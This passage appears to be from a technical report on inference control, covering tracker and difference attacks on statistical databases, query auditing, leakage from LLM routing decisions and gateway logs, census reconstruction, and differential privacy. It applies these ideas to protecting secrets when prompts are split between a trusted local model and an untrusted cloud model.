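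Raising the minimum group size, k, doesn't help much. The general tracker stops working only when k exceeds a quarter of n, and by then the system rejects about half of all possible group sizes. Denning and colleagues show that a pair of trackers, one inside the other, still works until k exceeds a third of n. Even above that limit, attacks on particular people often succeed.

Trackers are also easy to find. The paper cites a calculation that more than 99 per cent of possible groups often qualify as trackers if the values in each category are equally common. A varied population makes a database more useful for research, but it also makes a tracker more likely to exist. The paper concludes that no system can guarantee both complete secrecy for individuals and exact statistics for any group a user defines.

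### Limiting the overlap between queries

These attacks use groups that share most of their members, so a natural response is to limit the sharing. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, studied a rule under which every query covers exactly k people and any two queries have at most r people in common. They proved that a user who starts with no salaries needs at least

1 + (k − 1)/r

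queries to find one. With groups of 100 and an overlap of one person, that is 100 queries. With groups of 10 and an overlap of three, it is only four.

A user can get around the rule by combining permitted totals. For example, if the database gives total salaries for any three of four people, a, b, c and d, then any two different queries share two people. Three of the four possible totals include d. Adding those three together counts d's salary three times and each of the others twice. The user then subtracts twice the total for a, b and c and divides by three to get d's salary.

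Adam and Wortmann judged that the number of queries required is no real obstacle in typical settings. Limiting overlap also severely restricts honest users. A hospital that had published a figure for all its patients could not publish one for the patients on a particular treatment, because the second group lies entirely within the first. Denning and Schlörer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, dismissed overlap limits as impractical for this reason.

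Rules against repetition would suit prompts even less. The firm's three questions identify the target because they cover different traits, so such a rule would allow all three.

### Auditing the whole history

A more thorough approach is to record every answered query and calculate what the answers reveal together. Ivan Fellegi suggested this in 1972 but gave no practical method. Ten years later, Francis Chin and Gultekin Özsoyoğlu published a practical method, called Audit Expert, for queries that return totals.

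Each answered total is an equation whose unknowns are the individual salaries. Audit Expert stores the equations as rows of ones and zeros, with a column for each person and a one wherever the query covered that person. The department's two queries look like this, with the manager as F:

| Row | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First query | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 480,000 |
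| Second query | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 390,000 |
| First minus second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90,000 |

A row with a single non-zero entry means that the user can calculate that person's salary. Before answering a new query, the system adds the query's row to the table, simplifies the table by adding and subtracting rows, and refuses to answer if such a row appears. This catches difference attacks, trackers and any longer combination of totals, because they all work by adding and subtracting equations. The system doesn't have to store every query. It needs at most one row fewer than there are people, since any further row would reveal somebody's salary or repeat what the others imply.

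However, Audit Expert guarantees only that users can't calculate exact values of one confidential attribute from totals alone. It would allow a salary total for two people, from which either could work out the other's salary. It would also allow a political donation total of zero, which shows that everyone in the group gave nothing, because donations can't be negative. Refusing a query can itself disclose information. The work per query grows with the square of the number of people, so the method suits small databases.

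What users can learn also depends on who asks first. Once someone has the total for all six people in the department, nobody can have the total for the five, and vice versa. Choosing the largest set of queries that is safe to answer is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knew an efficient general method for solving such problems. A history check that approves prompts as they arrive has a similar weakness. Sending a minor question to the untrusted model on Monday may make it unsafe to send an important one on Wednesday, which the firm would then have to answer locally.

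Census offices avoid this by deciding what to withhold before they publish anything. If one cell of a table describes a single person, they blank it, along with enough other cells that nobody can recover it from the row and column totals. Others add noise to the answers. Denning and Schlörer thought that simple limits plus some noise gave acceptable protection for many uses.

### Inference channels in classified databases

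Military databases raised a broader version of the problem, because any kind of fact could be secret. A multilevel database labels each item with a classification and shows users only what their clearance allows. An inference channel is any way users can work out more highly classified information from less classified data. Ashby and colleagues take their distinction between aggregation and inference from this field, and rely on Teresa Lunt's definition of aggregation.

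Sushil Jajodia gives an example of inference in *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993), a collection of papers from a 1991 workshop. A plane's destination is secret, but the fuel needed for each destination is not. Anyone who learns how much fuel a plane is taking on can look up which destinations require that amount.

Thomas Hinke proposed finding such channels by drawing the database as a network, with things as points and relationships as lines. Here a secret line joins the plane to its destination, but a second route also connects them through the fuel. Software can search for pairs of points that have both a secret connection and a less secret one. This finds simple chains but misses more complicated deductions.

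Matthew Morgenstern defined the goal as making each item "safe for inference", meaning that its readers can't use it to learn about anything they aren't cleared to see. If an item isn't safe, the designer can raise its classification, unless it is already public. Ashby and colleagues add that reclassifying an item can open a new inference channel elsewhere.

How much a channel matters depends on what the user must add to the visible data. Thomas Garvey, Lunt and Mark Stickel, whose paper is also in the Burns collection, separate three cases. In a deductive channel, the secret follows from the visible data by logic alone, as when only one destination needs that much fuel. In an abductive channel, the user has to assume something extra, such as the plane carrying no reserve fuel. In a probabilistic channel, the designer estimates how likely users are to know the missing fact and compares the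 risk with a limit. They suggest giving each assumption a score, so that a conclusion that requires many unlikely assumptions counts as fairly safe. They also point out that once a database contains general rules, no procedure can always establish that it has no deductive channel.

Jajodia would tolerate the fuel channel if enough destinations need the same amount of fuel. The acquiring firm reasons the same way when it accepts 16 remaining possible companies but not four.

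Some systems checked for inference channels while people were using them. The LOCK Data Views project recorded which files low-clearance users had drawn on, and raised the classification of the next result when the files together would reveal too much. Amihai Motro, Donald Marks and Jajodia proposed a more precise method in 1994. The owner names a sensitive concept, such as the staff of Building 1, and sets how many of its records each user may see. The system counts distinct records, so repeating a query doesn't bring the user closer to the limit. It also counts queries that describe the same records in another way. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, for example, a query about the division counts too. A log of prompts would need both features, since people ask about the same thing repeatedly and in different words. The 1994 method handled only a single table and simple conditions.

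### The Chinese Wall rule

David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a much simpler way to use access history in 1989. Their "Chinese Wall" rule addresses conflicts of interest among consultants and financial advisers. It sorts client files into groups of competitors, such as banks. An adviser may open any bank's files first, but may not then open another bank's. *Lattice Based Access Control Models* shows how ordered security labels can enforce the same policy.

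The acquiring firm could put its questions about sector, country and size into one group and let each provider see only one question from that group. Software can enforce this with a simple lookup, without reasoning about what the questions imply, as long as something labels each question correctly. But somebody must think of the dangerous group in advance. If the firm also asks about the target's unusual pension scheme, and nobody has listed pensions, the software will let that question through.

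### Background knowledge and collusion

A history check can be complete only if it includes everything the observer knows, and no system has that information. Jajodia calls this the biggest difficulty in the field. Researchers often made the problem manageable by assuming that users knew only what the database told them, but real users know more. In an example from *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Özsoyoğlu, 1991), a user who knows that every warship carries the same weapons can fill in records that the system withheld.

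Someone who already knows one value can use published totals to work out another. Dobkin and colleagues describe nine political donors and 12 published totals, each covering three of the donors. Suppose a steel company in the Northeast knows that it gave $60,000. The total for the Northeast is $90,000, so the region's other two donors, both in sugar, gave $30,000 between them. The sugar industry's three donors gave $120,000, so the third gave $90,000. The company could not have worked this out from those two totals without knowing its own donation.

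Users can collude to get around a system that checks each query only against the same user's earlier ones. If one employee asks for the total of six salaries and another asks for the total of five of them, neither record looks suspicious, but the difference between the totals is the sixth salary. Ashby and colleagues add that a patient user can spread the queries over a longer period than the system keeps its records.

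Queries are easier to track in a split task because the data owner sends them all and can record them in one place. The log should cover the whole organisation, since two departments can together reveal a secret by each sending the same provider a question that is harmless on its own, as with the two colluding employees. It should keep every relevant fragment, starting with the first, for as long as the secret matters. Keeping a separate log for each provider is safe only if the providers don't pool what they receive, which the owner can't see.

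In their survey, Adam and Wortmann found no single method that prevented both exact and approximate disclosure, but they thought it was too early to give up on auditing. In 1996, Ashby and colleagues wrote that database software alone can't fully solve the inference problem, because it depends on what the data means. A later review, *Secure data outsourcing in presence of the inference problem*, describes unresolved problems when companies store their databases in the cloud.

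### A history check for prompts

Language models remove one obstacle that these researchers faced, because a model can read ordinary text and suggest what it implies. A check on outgoing prompts could work as follows:

1. The router records every fragment it sends, with a separate log for each observer.
2. Before sending a new fragment, it gives a local model the log, the fragment and the background knowledge from the observer profile.
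3. The local model lists what a reader could infer, and the router compares this with the written policy.
4. If the new fragment would cross the threshold, the router rewrites the query or answers it locally.

This method runs a reconstruction test before each query instead of after the task. For the acquiring firm, it would allow the shipbuilding question to go to the untrusted model and leave the question about South Korean merger filings to the local model.

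The local model should guess the protected fact before being shown it, because otherwise it may find hints in text that would reveal nothing to an outsider. The router can then compare the guess with the fact.

The check depends on the ability of the model that runs it, and the provider's model is probably stronger. Patil and colleagues also found that a record of earlier questions doesn't help every model. If a small local model finds no leak, that is therefore weak evidence that the fragments are safe. But a person can easily verify a warning that names a specific inference.

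Rereading the log also takes a lot of computation. If a project sends 200 fragments of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), checking each fragment alone means reading 100,000 tokens, while checking each together with all the earlier ones means reading about 10 million. A running summary would reduce the reading, but it might drop a detail that matters later. For example, it would probably leave out a customer number, and the check would then miss the link when the number appears again.

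The log is also sensitive because it collects every fragment in order. It has to stay inside the trusted boundary, and the owner should delete it once the secret expires.

Early work on warning users before they send a prompt checks single messages. The University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a dataset of nearly 250,000 real chatbot queries, in which an AI system marked more than 150,000 phrases that reveal something private. The system decided whether each message disclosed anything about the user, such as travel plans or work details, then picked out the words that did so and wrote a short explanation. The researchers used the data to train small models that can run on a personal device, and report that these can detect privacy risks better than much larger cloud models.

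As the university describes it, the method judges each message separately, so it would not detect what three messages reveal together. But its type of output would be useful in a system that also checks earlier messages. For example, a warning could highlight the words "South Korea" and explain that Monday's question already revealed the sector. Unlike a bare refusal, this would show the employee what to change.

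Other recent systems do consider earlier queries, but Gurung and colleagues' classifier considers only the most recent ones, and Langiu's conversation monitor is untested.

### Why text is harder to audit than totals

Audit Expert can calculate exactly what a user could infer from the answers to their queries, at least if the user knows nothing else. It can do this because the people in the database are known, each query selects some of them, and each answer is an equation involving their salaries.

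Nobody can write such a list for prompts, because a sentence might bear on too many facts. A question about financing a $2 billion purchase, for example, might also suggest when the purchase will happen, or that the buyer is short of cash. Most of these conclusions are also only probable, so no calculation can determine when a reader knows the secret. Even if a model finds no inference in the log, a reader might still be able to draw one.

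An organisation can recover some of the exactness by restricting what it sends. Suppose the firm's staff can reach the outside model only through a form with fixed wording and three fields: sector, country and size. The router can then count the companies that fit all the forms sent so far, and the count is exact for an observer who has only the list of 64.

The staff lose the freedom to explain what they need, but they may get more questions answered. Denning and Schlörer noticed that a database that let users join conditions only with "and", not "or" or "not", could safely release more figures, and more accurate ones, than one that accepted any query. Similarly, the form lets the firm go right up to its limit of 10 candidates, whereas with free text it has to stop well before that in case its local model has missed a clue.

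## What refusals and routing decisions reveal

A system that checks each query against earlier ones can reveal a secret by refusing to answer. Suppose a database holds three numbers, a, b and c, and refuses any query whose answer would let the user work out one of them exactly. A user asks for the largest of the three and gets 5. The user then asks for the larger of a and b, and the database refuses. An answer of 5 would have been harmless, because either a or b could be 5 and c could be anything up to 5. The true answer must therefore be less than 5, so c is 5.

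*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) showed that leakage through refusals is a general problem for systems that decide query by query whether to answer. Existing methods could check whether a finished list of answers had exposed anything, but designers can't simply apply them to live queries, because the user also learns from the refusals.

A system that doesn't keep track of its own refusals can leak the information it is meant to protect. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example with three numbers between 0 and 100, where the database refuses any query whose answer would narrow one of them to a range one unit wide. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, so the user knows that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. It then reports that the second and third add up to 50, which would be harmless without the earlier refusal. Since the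 second number can't be 99 or more, the user now knows that the first two lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

### Deciding without looking at the secret

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed that the system decide whether to refuse a query using only that query, the earlier queries and their answers. The user has all of these and could predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new. The researchers called this simulatable auditing because the user could simulate the auditor.

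This approach also withholds harmless answers. Once the user knows that the largest of the three numbers is 5, some possible answers to the second query would expose c, so the system must refuse that query every time, even when the true answer is 5, which is harmless. In Shmatikov's example, the system could never give the sum of the first two numbers, although that sum would be dangerous in only about one in 10,000 cases if the numbers are random and evenly spread.

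Audit Expert's basic check on totals depends only on which people each query covers, so its refusals don't reveal the values being totalled. If the designer added a rule against releasing a total of zero, anyone who knew the earlier queries could tell when a refusal came from the new rule and infer that the total was zero.

*Simulatable auditing* also proposes a probabilistic standard and shows how to audit totals under it. The standard limits how much the answers can change the probability that a value lies in any small interval. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead calculates everything that each refusal reveals and takes this into account when deciding whether to answer later queries, which requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

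### What a missing question tells the provider

The provider in a split task sees only the queries that reach it, not the refusals, but it may notice that an expected query is missing. If the acquiring firm's router sends out the question about shipbuilding contracts but answers the one about merger filings locally, a provider that knows how takeovers work might wonder why the firm never asked about filings.

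With the original list of 64 companies, the missing question reveals nothing about the country. Each country has four shipbuilders, so the firm's limit of 10 remaining companies blocks the question whichever country it names. But suppose 12 of the 16 shipbuilders were South Korean and the other four were elsewhere. The router would send a question about South Korean filings, which leaves 12 companies, and withhold a question about any other country. A provider that knew the rule and expected such a question could infer from its absence that the target was one of the other four.

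A simulatable router would withhold the country question in both cases, so a firm buying a South Korean shipbuilder would lose an answer it could have had within its limit.

Gaps are weaker evidence than refusals, since the firm may have asked its lawyers or another provider instead. Gaps are easier to interpret when the work follows a known pattern. In Wang and colleagues' workflow, the local model sends a follow-up question only if the general method fails on the real data, so a provider that receives one can infer that the method failed on that data.

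An employee who doesn't know about the deal could learn more than the provider. Suppose the router shows its choices and shares one history across the company. If it sends the employee's question about Japanese merger filings to the provider but keeps the same question about South Korea local, that suggests the deal involves South Korea. A warning that Monday's question already revealed the sector would help the employee identify the deal. The firm should block questions about every country, or limit such explanations to people who already know about the deal.

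Some systems send the provider a signal with every word. In cloud-edge collaborative decoding, a local model with the private text and a cloud model without it each calculate probabilities for the next word, and the system combines them. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) reports that the local model's uploaded probabilities, or the chosen words that keep the two models synchronized, can expose private text that never left the local machine. The paper's remedy, CoVEIL, chooses each signal by weighing its usefulness against what it exposes.

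### What a gateway log records

Many organisations send requests through a gateway, software that connects staff to several models and keeps a log for billing and monitoring. Someone who reads the log can see each routing choice directly.

Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, surveyed eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms. At least six can record which model each caller used without keeping any text, and some do so by default. In OpenRouter organisations, every member can see the model, cost and timing of everyone else's requests. By default, LiteLLM, another gateway, never deletes its spending logs.

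To measure what such records reveal, Chen ran three routers on 1.7 million real chatbot requests from the public collections WildChat and LMSYS. RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001 choose between a cheap model and a stronger one to balance cost against quality, while the third router sorts requests by subject. Because logs often include the length of a request, Chen compared sensitive requests with others of similar length. Each router was set to send half of the ordinary requests to the stronger model. The table shows how much more or less often sensitive requests went to that model.

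| Requests | RouteLLM | notdiamond-0001 | Status of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, all | −32 points | −28 points | Planned in advance |
| Harassment, new prompts only | −19 points | −17 points | Added after the main analysis |
| Self-harm, all | −24 points | −10 points | Planned in advance |
| Self-harm, new prompts only | −19 points | −3 points, possibly zero | Added after the main analysis |
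| Sexual content, all | +10 points | −5 points | Planned, but secondary |
| Medical, all | −33 points | −15 points | Exploratory |

The smaller figures for harassment and self-harm are more trustworthy. People often submit the same prompts to public chatbots, and 61 per cent of the harassment requests in the main test repeated a prompt from the earlier exploratory data. The medical results are exploratory because the AI models that labelled those requests fell short of the accuracy Chen had required in advance.

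### From single choices to a person

Chen also tested whether a series of routing decisions could reveal who often asks about health. The test compared WildChat users at least a fifth of whose requests were medical with users who made no medical requests. The attacker saw only how many of a user's first 20 requests RouteLLM sent to the stronger model.

This gave an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.54 for length alone. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the attacker scores a randomly chosen frequent asker higher than a randomly chosen user from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 0.71 result missed the target of 0.75 that Chen had pre-registered (fixed in writing before the analysis), and it is exploratory because it relies on the same medical labels.

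An AUC of 0.71 is far too low to identify individuals reliably. The test included about 16 users with no medical requests for every frequent asker, so an employer who flagged people this way would probably be wrong about most of them, and those wrongly flagged could still suffer for it. Deleting the itemised log would help little, because the attacker needed only a total that a bill might show. In a related test, the full log raised the AUC by only about 0.02.

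These routers chose by estimated difficulty or subject, and they leaked because those estimates happened to vary with the topic. A router that chooses by sensitivity leaks more directly. If it keeps only sensitive queries local, every "local" entry in its log marks a query as sensitive. Chen makes this point but did not test such a router. The closest evidence is the subject router, whose "health" label gave an AUC of 0.92. That figure is probably too high, because the router's labels also helped select which requests the AI judges read.

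An administrator at the acquiring firm who sees a week of "local" entries in the routing log from two people in corporate development could infer that something secret is under way, though not which company is the target. The log is harder to interpret if the router also sends easy questions to the local model.

Encrypting a query doesn't stop a gateway from recording which model answered it. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work jointly on data that none of them can read, to hide a query from the company that runs the router. The method is about 20 times faster than a straightforward version, but it has the same limitation.

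### Equalising the routing rates

One defence is to send the same share of each topic to the stronger model. Chen tested a version that does this separately for each range of request lengths, picking the requests in each group that the router scored highest. It cut RouteLLM's medical gap from 33 points to 0.1 with perfect topic labels, but only to 15 with a lightweight classifier.

Equalising the rates changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on a benchmark with known answers. There was little accuracy to lose there, because RouteLLM's choices were already 1.3 points less accurate than random ones with the same budget. Even with perfect labels, the defence protected individuals only partly, lowering the AUC for frequent medical askers from 0.72 to 0.60.

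Each topic also needs its own adjustment. When Chen treated four sensitive topics as one group, medical questions went from 24 points below the ordinary rate to 14 points above it, while psychology questions stayed 14 points below.

A sensitivity router can't equalise its rates as easily, because it has to keep every sensitive query local and would therefore have to keep every harmless one local too. It can still make the log less revealing by answering some harmless queries locally. Suppose 10 per cent of queries are sensitive, and the router also answers a random 30 per cent of the harmless ones locally. Only about 27 per cent of the queries marked "local" are then sensitive, rather than all of them. However, 27 per cent of all queries are harmless ones that get a weaker answer only to obscure the log. An observer can also still be certain that the router considered any query marked "remote"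 harmless.

### Randomising the choice

Gaikwad (2025), in *AVEC*, proves that no fixed rule of this kind can satisfy differential privacy. If changing one name in a query changes its route, anyone who sees the route can tell the two versions apart with certainty. AVEC therefore sometimes flips the local-or-remote choice at random. It uses PRISM's formula for replacing entities, setting K = 2 because there are two routes. An observer's advantage in telling the versions apart, measured from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), is then at most tanh(ε/2). With ε = 1, the router keeps 73 per cent of its choices and the advantage is at most 0.46. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.05, but the router flips almost half of its choices. These limits apply to a single choice, and the privacy loss adds up over a series of them.

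Flipping is risky against the provider, because the provider knows whether a query arrived. The router can mislead it only by actually changing the route, which means sending some queries it would otherwise have kept. AVEC also randomises names and other detected details in whatever it sends, but the acquiring firm's questions contain almost no details that a detector would find, so one flip could send the question that takes the firm below its limit.

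Gaikwad tested AVEC only in simulation, with simple rules standing in for the language models. The simulation measured costs and how many queries were sent out, not whether an attacker could infer the routing choices. The stated noise scale also looks odd. AVEC adds noise with a scale of 30 to each query's privacy budget, which is at most 0.1 before the noise is added. Noise that large would overwhelm any adjustment for the query's sensitivity.

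### Fixed schedules and cover traffic

Timing can reveal which protection the router applied, even if nobody logs the choice. Rephrasing took far longer than redaction in the tests by Agyemang and colleagues, so a provider waiting for the next message in an exchange may be able to tell them apart by the delay. Chen didn't measure timing, but describes earlier research in which network observers inferred the topic of encrypted chats from the size and timing of data packets, or identified which model had replied.

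A fixed schedule removes much of this signal. For example, the firm could send one prompt every 15 minutes of an eight-hour day, or 32 in total. If the staff have 12 real queries, software fills the other 20 slots with cover traffic, which is prompts sent only to hide the real ones. The provider sees 32 prompts every working day, whether or not a deal is under way. The firm pays for 20 unnecessary answers, and staff have to wait for the next slot to send a query. The cover prompts must also resemble real work, which is difficult to achieve. If none of them mentions merger filings, real queries about those filings can still stand out to the provider.

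To avoid leaking information, a routing schedule must not depend on what people ask. Chen tested a defence that sent exactly half of each user's requests to the stronger model. RouteLLM freely chose a model for the first request in each pair, and the second request went to the other model. After 20 requests, every user had sent 10 to the stronger model, so an attacker could learn nothing from the total. But the log still contained RouteLLM's free choice for every odd-numbered request. In a later exploratory test, an attacker who used only those ten choices reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.53 for one who ignored the requests' positions.

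## Limiting total disclosure: reconstruction, composition and privacy budgets

Routing choices that each reveal little can together reveal a lot over a long history. Statistical agencies have the same problem with the figures they publish, and a census office can't track what its readers have already seen. For decades, agencies mostly judged each kind of release by itself. Some later began to limit what all their releases reveal together by using differential privacy, which has rules for adding up disclosures.

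### Why one blank cell leads to more

Suppose a health agency wants to publish a table of how many patients at three clinics have a certain condition, broken down by age group. Only one patient at the North clinic is between 40 and 64, so the agency hides that cell.

| Clinic | Under 40 | 40–64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | hidden | 9 | 22 |
| South | 8 | 14 | 11 | 33 |
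| East | 10 | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | 26 | 78 |

A reader can recover the hidden number from the row total, since 22 − 12 − 9 = 1. Hiding the 9 as well doesn't help, because the reader can still use the 40–64 column, where 22 − 14 − 7 = 1. The agency has to hide at least four cells that form a rectangle, such as the 1 and 9 at North and the 14 and 11 at South. The reader can then work out only that the first cell is between 0 and 10. Statisticians call hiding the sensitive cell primary suppression, and hiding the other three complementary suppression.

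Even blanking four cells fails if the hidden figures appear elsewhere. If a separate report on elderly patients gives the 9 for North, the reader can subtract again and get 1. North Carolina's budget office (OSBM, 2026) notes that agencies must often suppress values in other tables too, which can create "cascading data gaps".

### Two anonymous releases and one patient

Hospitals and agencies also publish individual records without names. A common safeguard is to make details such as age and address vaguer until several records match on them. A release is k-anonymous if every record shares its identifying details with at least k − 1 others.

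*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows how k-anonymity fails when two organisations publish data separately. In its example, two hospitals in one city release patient records, one with k = 4 and the other with k = 6. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and has visited both hospitals.

| Release | Records that fit Alice | Conditions in those records |
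|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection |
| Second hospital | 6 | AIDS, tuberculosis, flu, cancer |
| Both | – | AIDS |

Each hospital has kept its promise, but only one condition is on both lists, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis. The acquiring firm's original rule, which required each query to leave at least 10 possible companies, failed in the same way.

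The attacker must know the exact conditions in each group and be able to tell which group Alice belongs to. Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of census records. From each set they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, made each sample k-anonymous separately, and treated occupation as the secret. With k = 5, the overlap revealed the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of the shared people in the first set and about 60 per cent in the second. It narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer for more than 60 per cent of the shared people in the first set and about 95 per cent in the second.

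A larger k reduced the damage, as did two stricter rules that control the mix of secret values within each group. Neither rule prevented the attack, because two varied lists can still have only one entry in common. These rates assume that the attacker always finds the right group. For one type of anonymisation, a simple method found it about 70 per cent of the time.

### How much noise many answers need

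Agencies can also publish inexact figures. Tracker attacks had already shown that exact totals can't reliably hide individuals, and in 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved the same for slightly inexact totals.

Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether the person has a disease. An attacker chooses groups and asks how many people in each have the disease, and the database adds an error to every count. If the errors are much smaller than √n, the attacker can recover nearly all the bits with a feasible amount of computing and not vastly more than n questions.

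The attacker looks for a candidate database whose counts fit all the answers. A candidate that was wrong about many people would give clearly wrong counts for some groups, so any candidate that fits every answer must be nearly correct.

For a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem describes how the noise must grow with the database. A service therefore can't answer a very large number of questions about any group with errors of only two or three people and still protect everyone. An agency can still give a few accurate answers, or many noisy ones. Dinur and Nissim gave examples in which noise of roughly √n was enough to protect privacy.

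### Rebuilding the 2010 census

In 2010, the US Census Bureau restricted the release of individual records more tightly than the release of tables. It published records only as a 10 per cent sample, and only for areas with at least 100,000 people. But it published tables for single census blocks, some with one resident, because it assumed that totals were less revealing than records. It protected the tables mainly by swapping the locations of some households.

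*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption by using 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to rebuild a record for every person, with block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The researchers did the work as employees or contractors of the Bureau, though the paper gives their own views.

Reconstructing the records of a small block requires no special software. One table shows that a certain block in South Dakota has a single resident, who is white. A second shows a white man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that the resident is not Hispanic. Together they show that the resident is a non-Hispanic white man aged 25 to 29, although no single table contains that full description.

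For larger blocks, a program searches for a set of records that matches every published total. Each total is an equation whose unknowns are whole numbers of people. A second program then calculates how much any two solutions could differ. If they cannot differ, only one set of records fits, and an attacker can establish this without seeing any confidential data. For example, only one set fits a block in Alabama with 16 residents, so anyone who knows the name and age of its only man aged 67 to 69 can learn his race from the tables.

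When the researchers grouped ages into 38 bands, only one solution existed for 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An earlier version without two of the tables, both about race, had uniquely determined the records of 83 million people, so adding those tables exposed another 14 million.

### The dispute over the baseline

The rebuilt records contain no names, so Abowd and colleagues matched them by block, sex and age to commercial databases from around 2010. The matching linked a race and ethnicity to 166 million named people, and 68 million of these results agreed with the confidential census answers.

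Muralidhar (2022) objected to earlier versions of this work in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities. Calculating how far the reconstructions can differ largely answers this. For 97 million people there is no alternative reconstruction in the age bands used, and across the whole country any two reconstructions differ in at most about a fifth of their records.

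Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, among others, objected that guessing would do about as well. Most Americans live among people of the same race and ethnicity, so an attacker who always names the most common answer in the block is usually right. Abowd and colleagues confirm this for the population as a whole, but not for unusual people:

| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Correct, all people | Correct, unusual people |
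|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| Most common answer in the block | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's make-up | 39.9% | 20.9% |

The unusual people differ from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, are the only ones there of their sex and age band, and live in blocks with only one possible reconstruction. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity always fails for these people because they were chosen for not matching it, so the 20.9 per cent is the fairer comparison. The 95.4 per cent also counts only people for whom the attacker found a match. The commercial files held about 908,000 of the unusual people, and the attack got 560,000 of them right, or 62 per cent.

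The gap is still very large. According to Abowd and colleagues, the right baseline is what an attacker could infer about a person who had never answered the census. In one West Virginia county, 96.7 per cent of people identify only as white, so the county's makeup alone lets a reader make a good guess about any resident's race, even if that resident never returned the form. Residents who identify differently lose more privacy, because their own answers made the correct inference possible.

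A reconstruction test on a split task can mislead in the same way. If a hospital averages the results over all its patients, easy guesses about typical patients can hide near-certain disclosure about a few with rare conditions.

### Noise in the 2020 census, and the ban of 2026

The 2020 census was the first to use differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues applied its system to the 2010 data and repeated their attack. For the unusual people, the share of correct inferences fell from 95 to about 22 per cent, close to the rate expected from random guessing. Swapping the records of half of all homes lowered it only to 76 per cent.

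Noise also makes the figures less accurate, and critics said it distorted data used for elections and funding. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the state totals that decide how many seats each state gets in Congress had no noise, but the detailed figures for drawing voting districts did.

The critics have since won the policy argument. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order in force since June 4, forbids the Census Bureau to add noise to any statistical product. The Bureau must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding them or using wider age bands, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that the ban covers swapping and synthetic data. Published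 results from the 2020 census stay as they are. The Bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish adapting the American Community Survey, its largest annual survey, by 2029.

The change has already disrupted that survey. On August 4, the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 one-year estimates, and IHEP (2026), a higher-education policy group, joined more than 100 organisations in protesting against it. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the data expert Beth Jarosz warns that neighbourhood figures are at risk and that the Bureau may be unable to publish data on rural communities.

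The order settles how much weight accuracy gets, but it doesn't refute the reconstruction. Coarser tables help by giving an attacker less precise equations, but the order doesn't limit how many tables the Bureau may publish. Abowd and colleagues calculated that withholding figures under the 1980 suppression rules would have removed up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level tables used for redistricting in 2010. Even then, the protection would not have been provable, because those rules included no complementary suppression of single cells.

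### What differential privacy guarantees

Let M be a procedure that adds randomness to its output, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. An observer comparing two possibilities for that person's data multiplies the earlier odds by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each, so the result can shift the odds by at most the same factor. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, which can raise a probability of 50 per cent to at most about 62 per cent.

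In the simplest case, a count, one person can change the true value by at most 1. If the agency adds random noise whose likelihood falls by a factor of e^ε for each additional unit of error, changing the true count by 1 changes the chance of publishing any particular number by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.5, the average error is about two people, whether the true count is 50 or 50,000.

The guarantee holds whatever the observer already knows. It also survives post-processing, so no calculation on the output can weaken it without using the original data again. Future models may extract more from a stored prompt, but they cannot extract more about one person from a differentially private count than the original ε allows.

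### Adding up a history

Composition bounds the combined disclosure from several releases from the same data. If the first release can shift the odds by a factor of e^ε₁ and the second by e^ε₂, together they can shift them by at most the product, e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the ε values add.

Suppose an agency makes 16 releases, each with ε = 0.5. Their total ε is 8, and the limit on the odds factor rises from about 1.65 for one release to e⁸, or about 2,981, for all 16. An attacker who began at even odds could then become 99.97 per cent certain. This is a worst case, and a real attacker may learn far less, but the 16 releases together guarantee little, even though each looks well protected.

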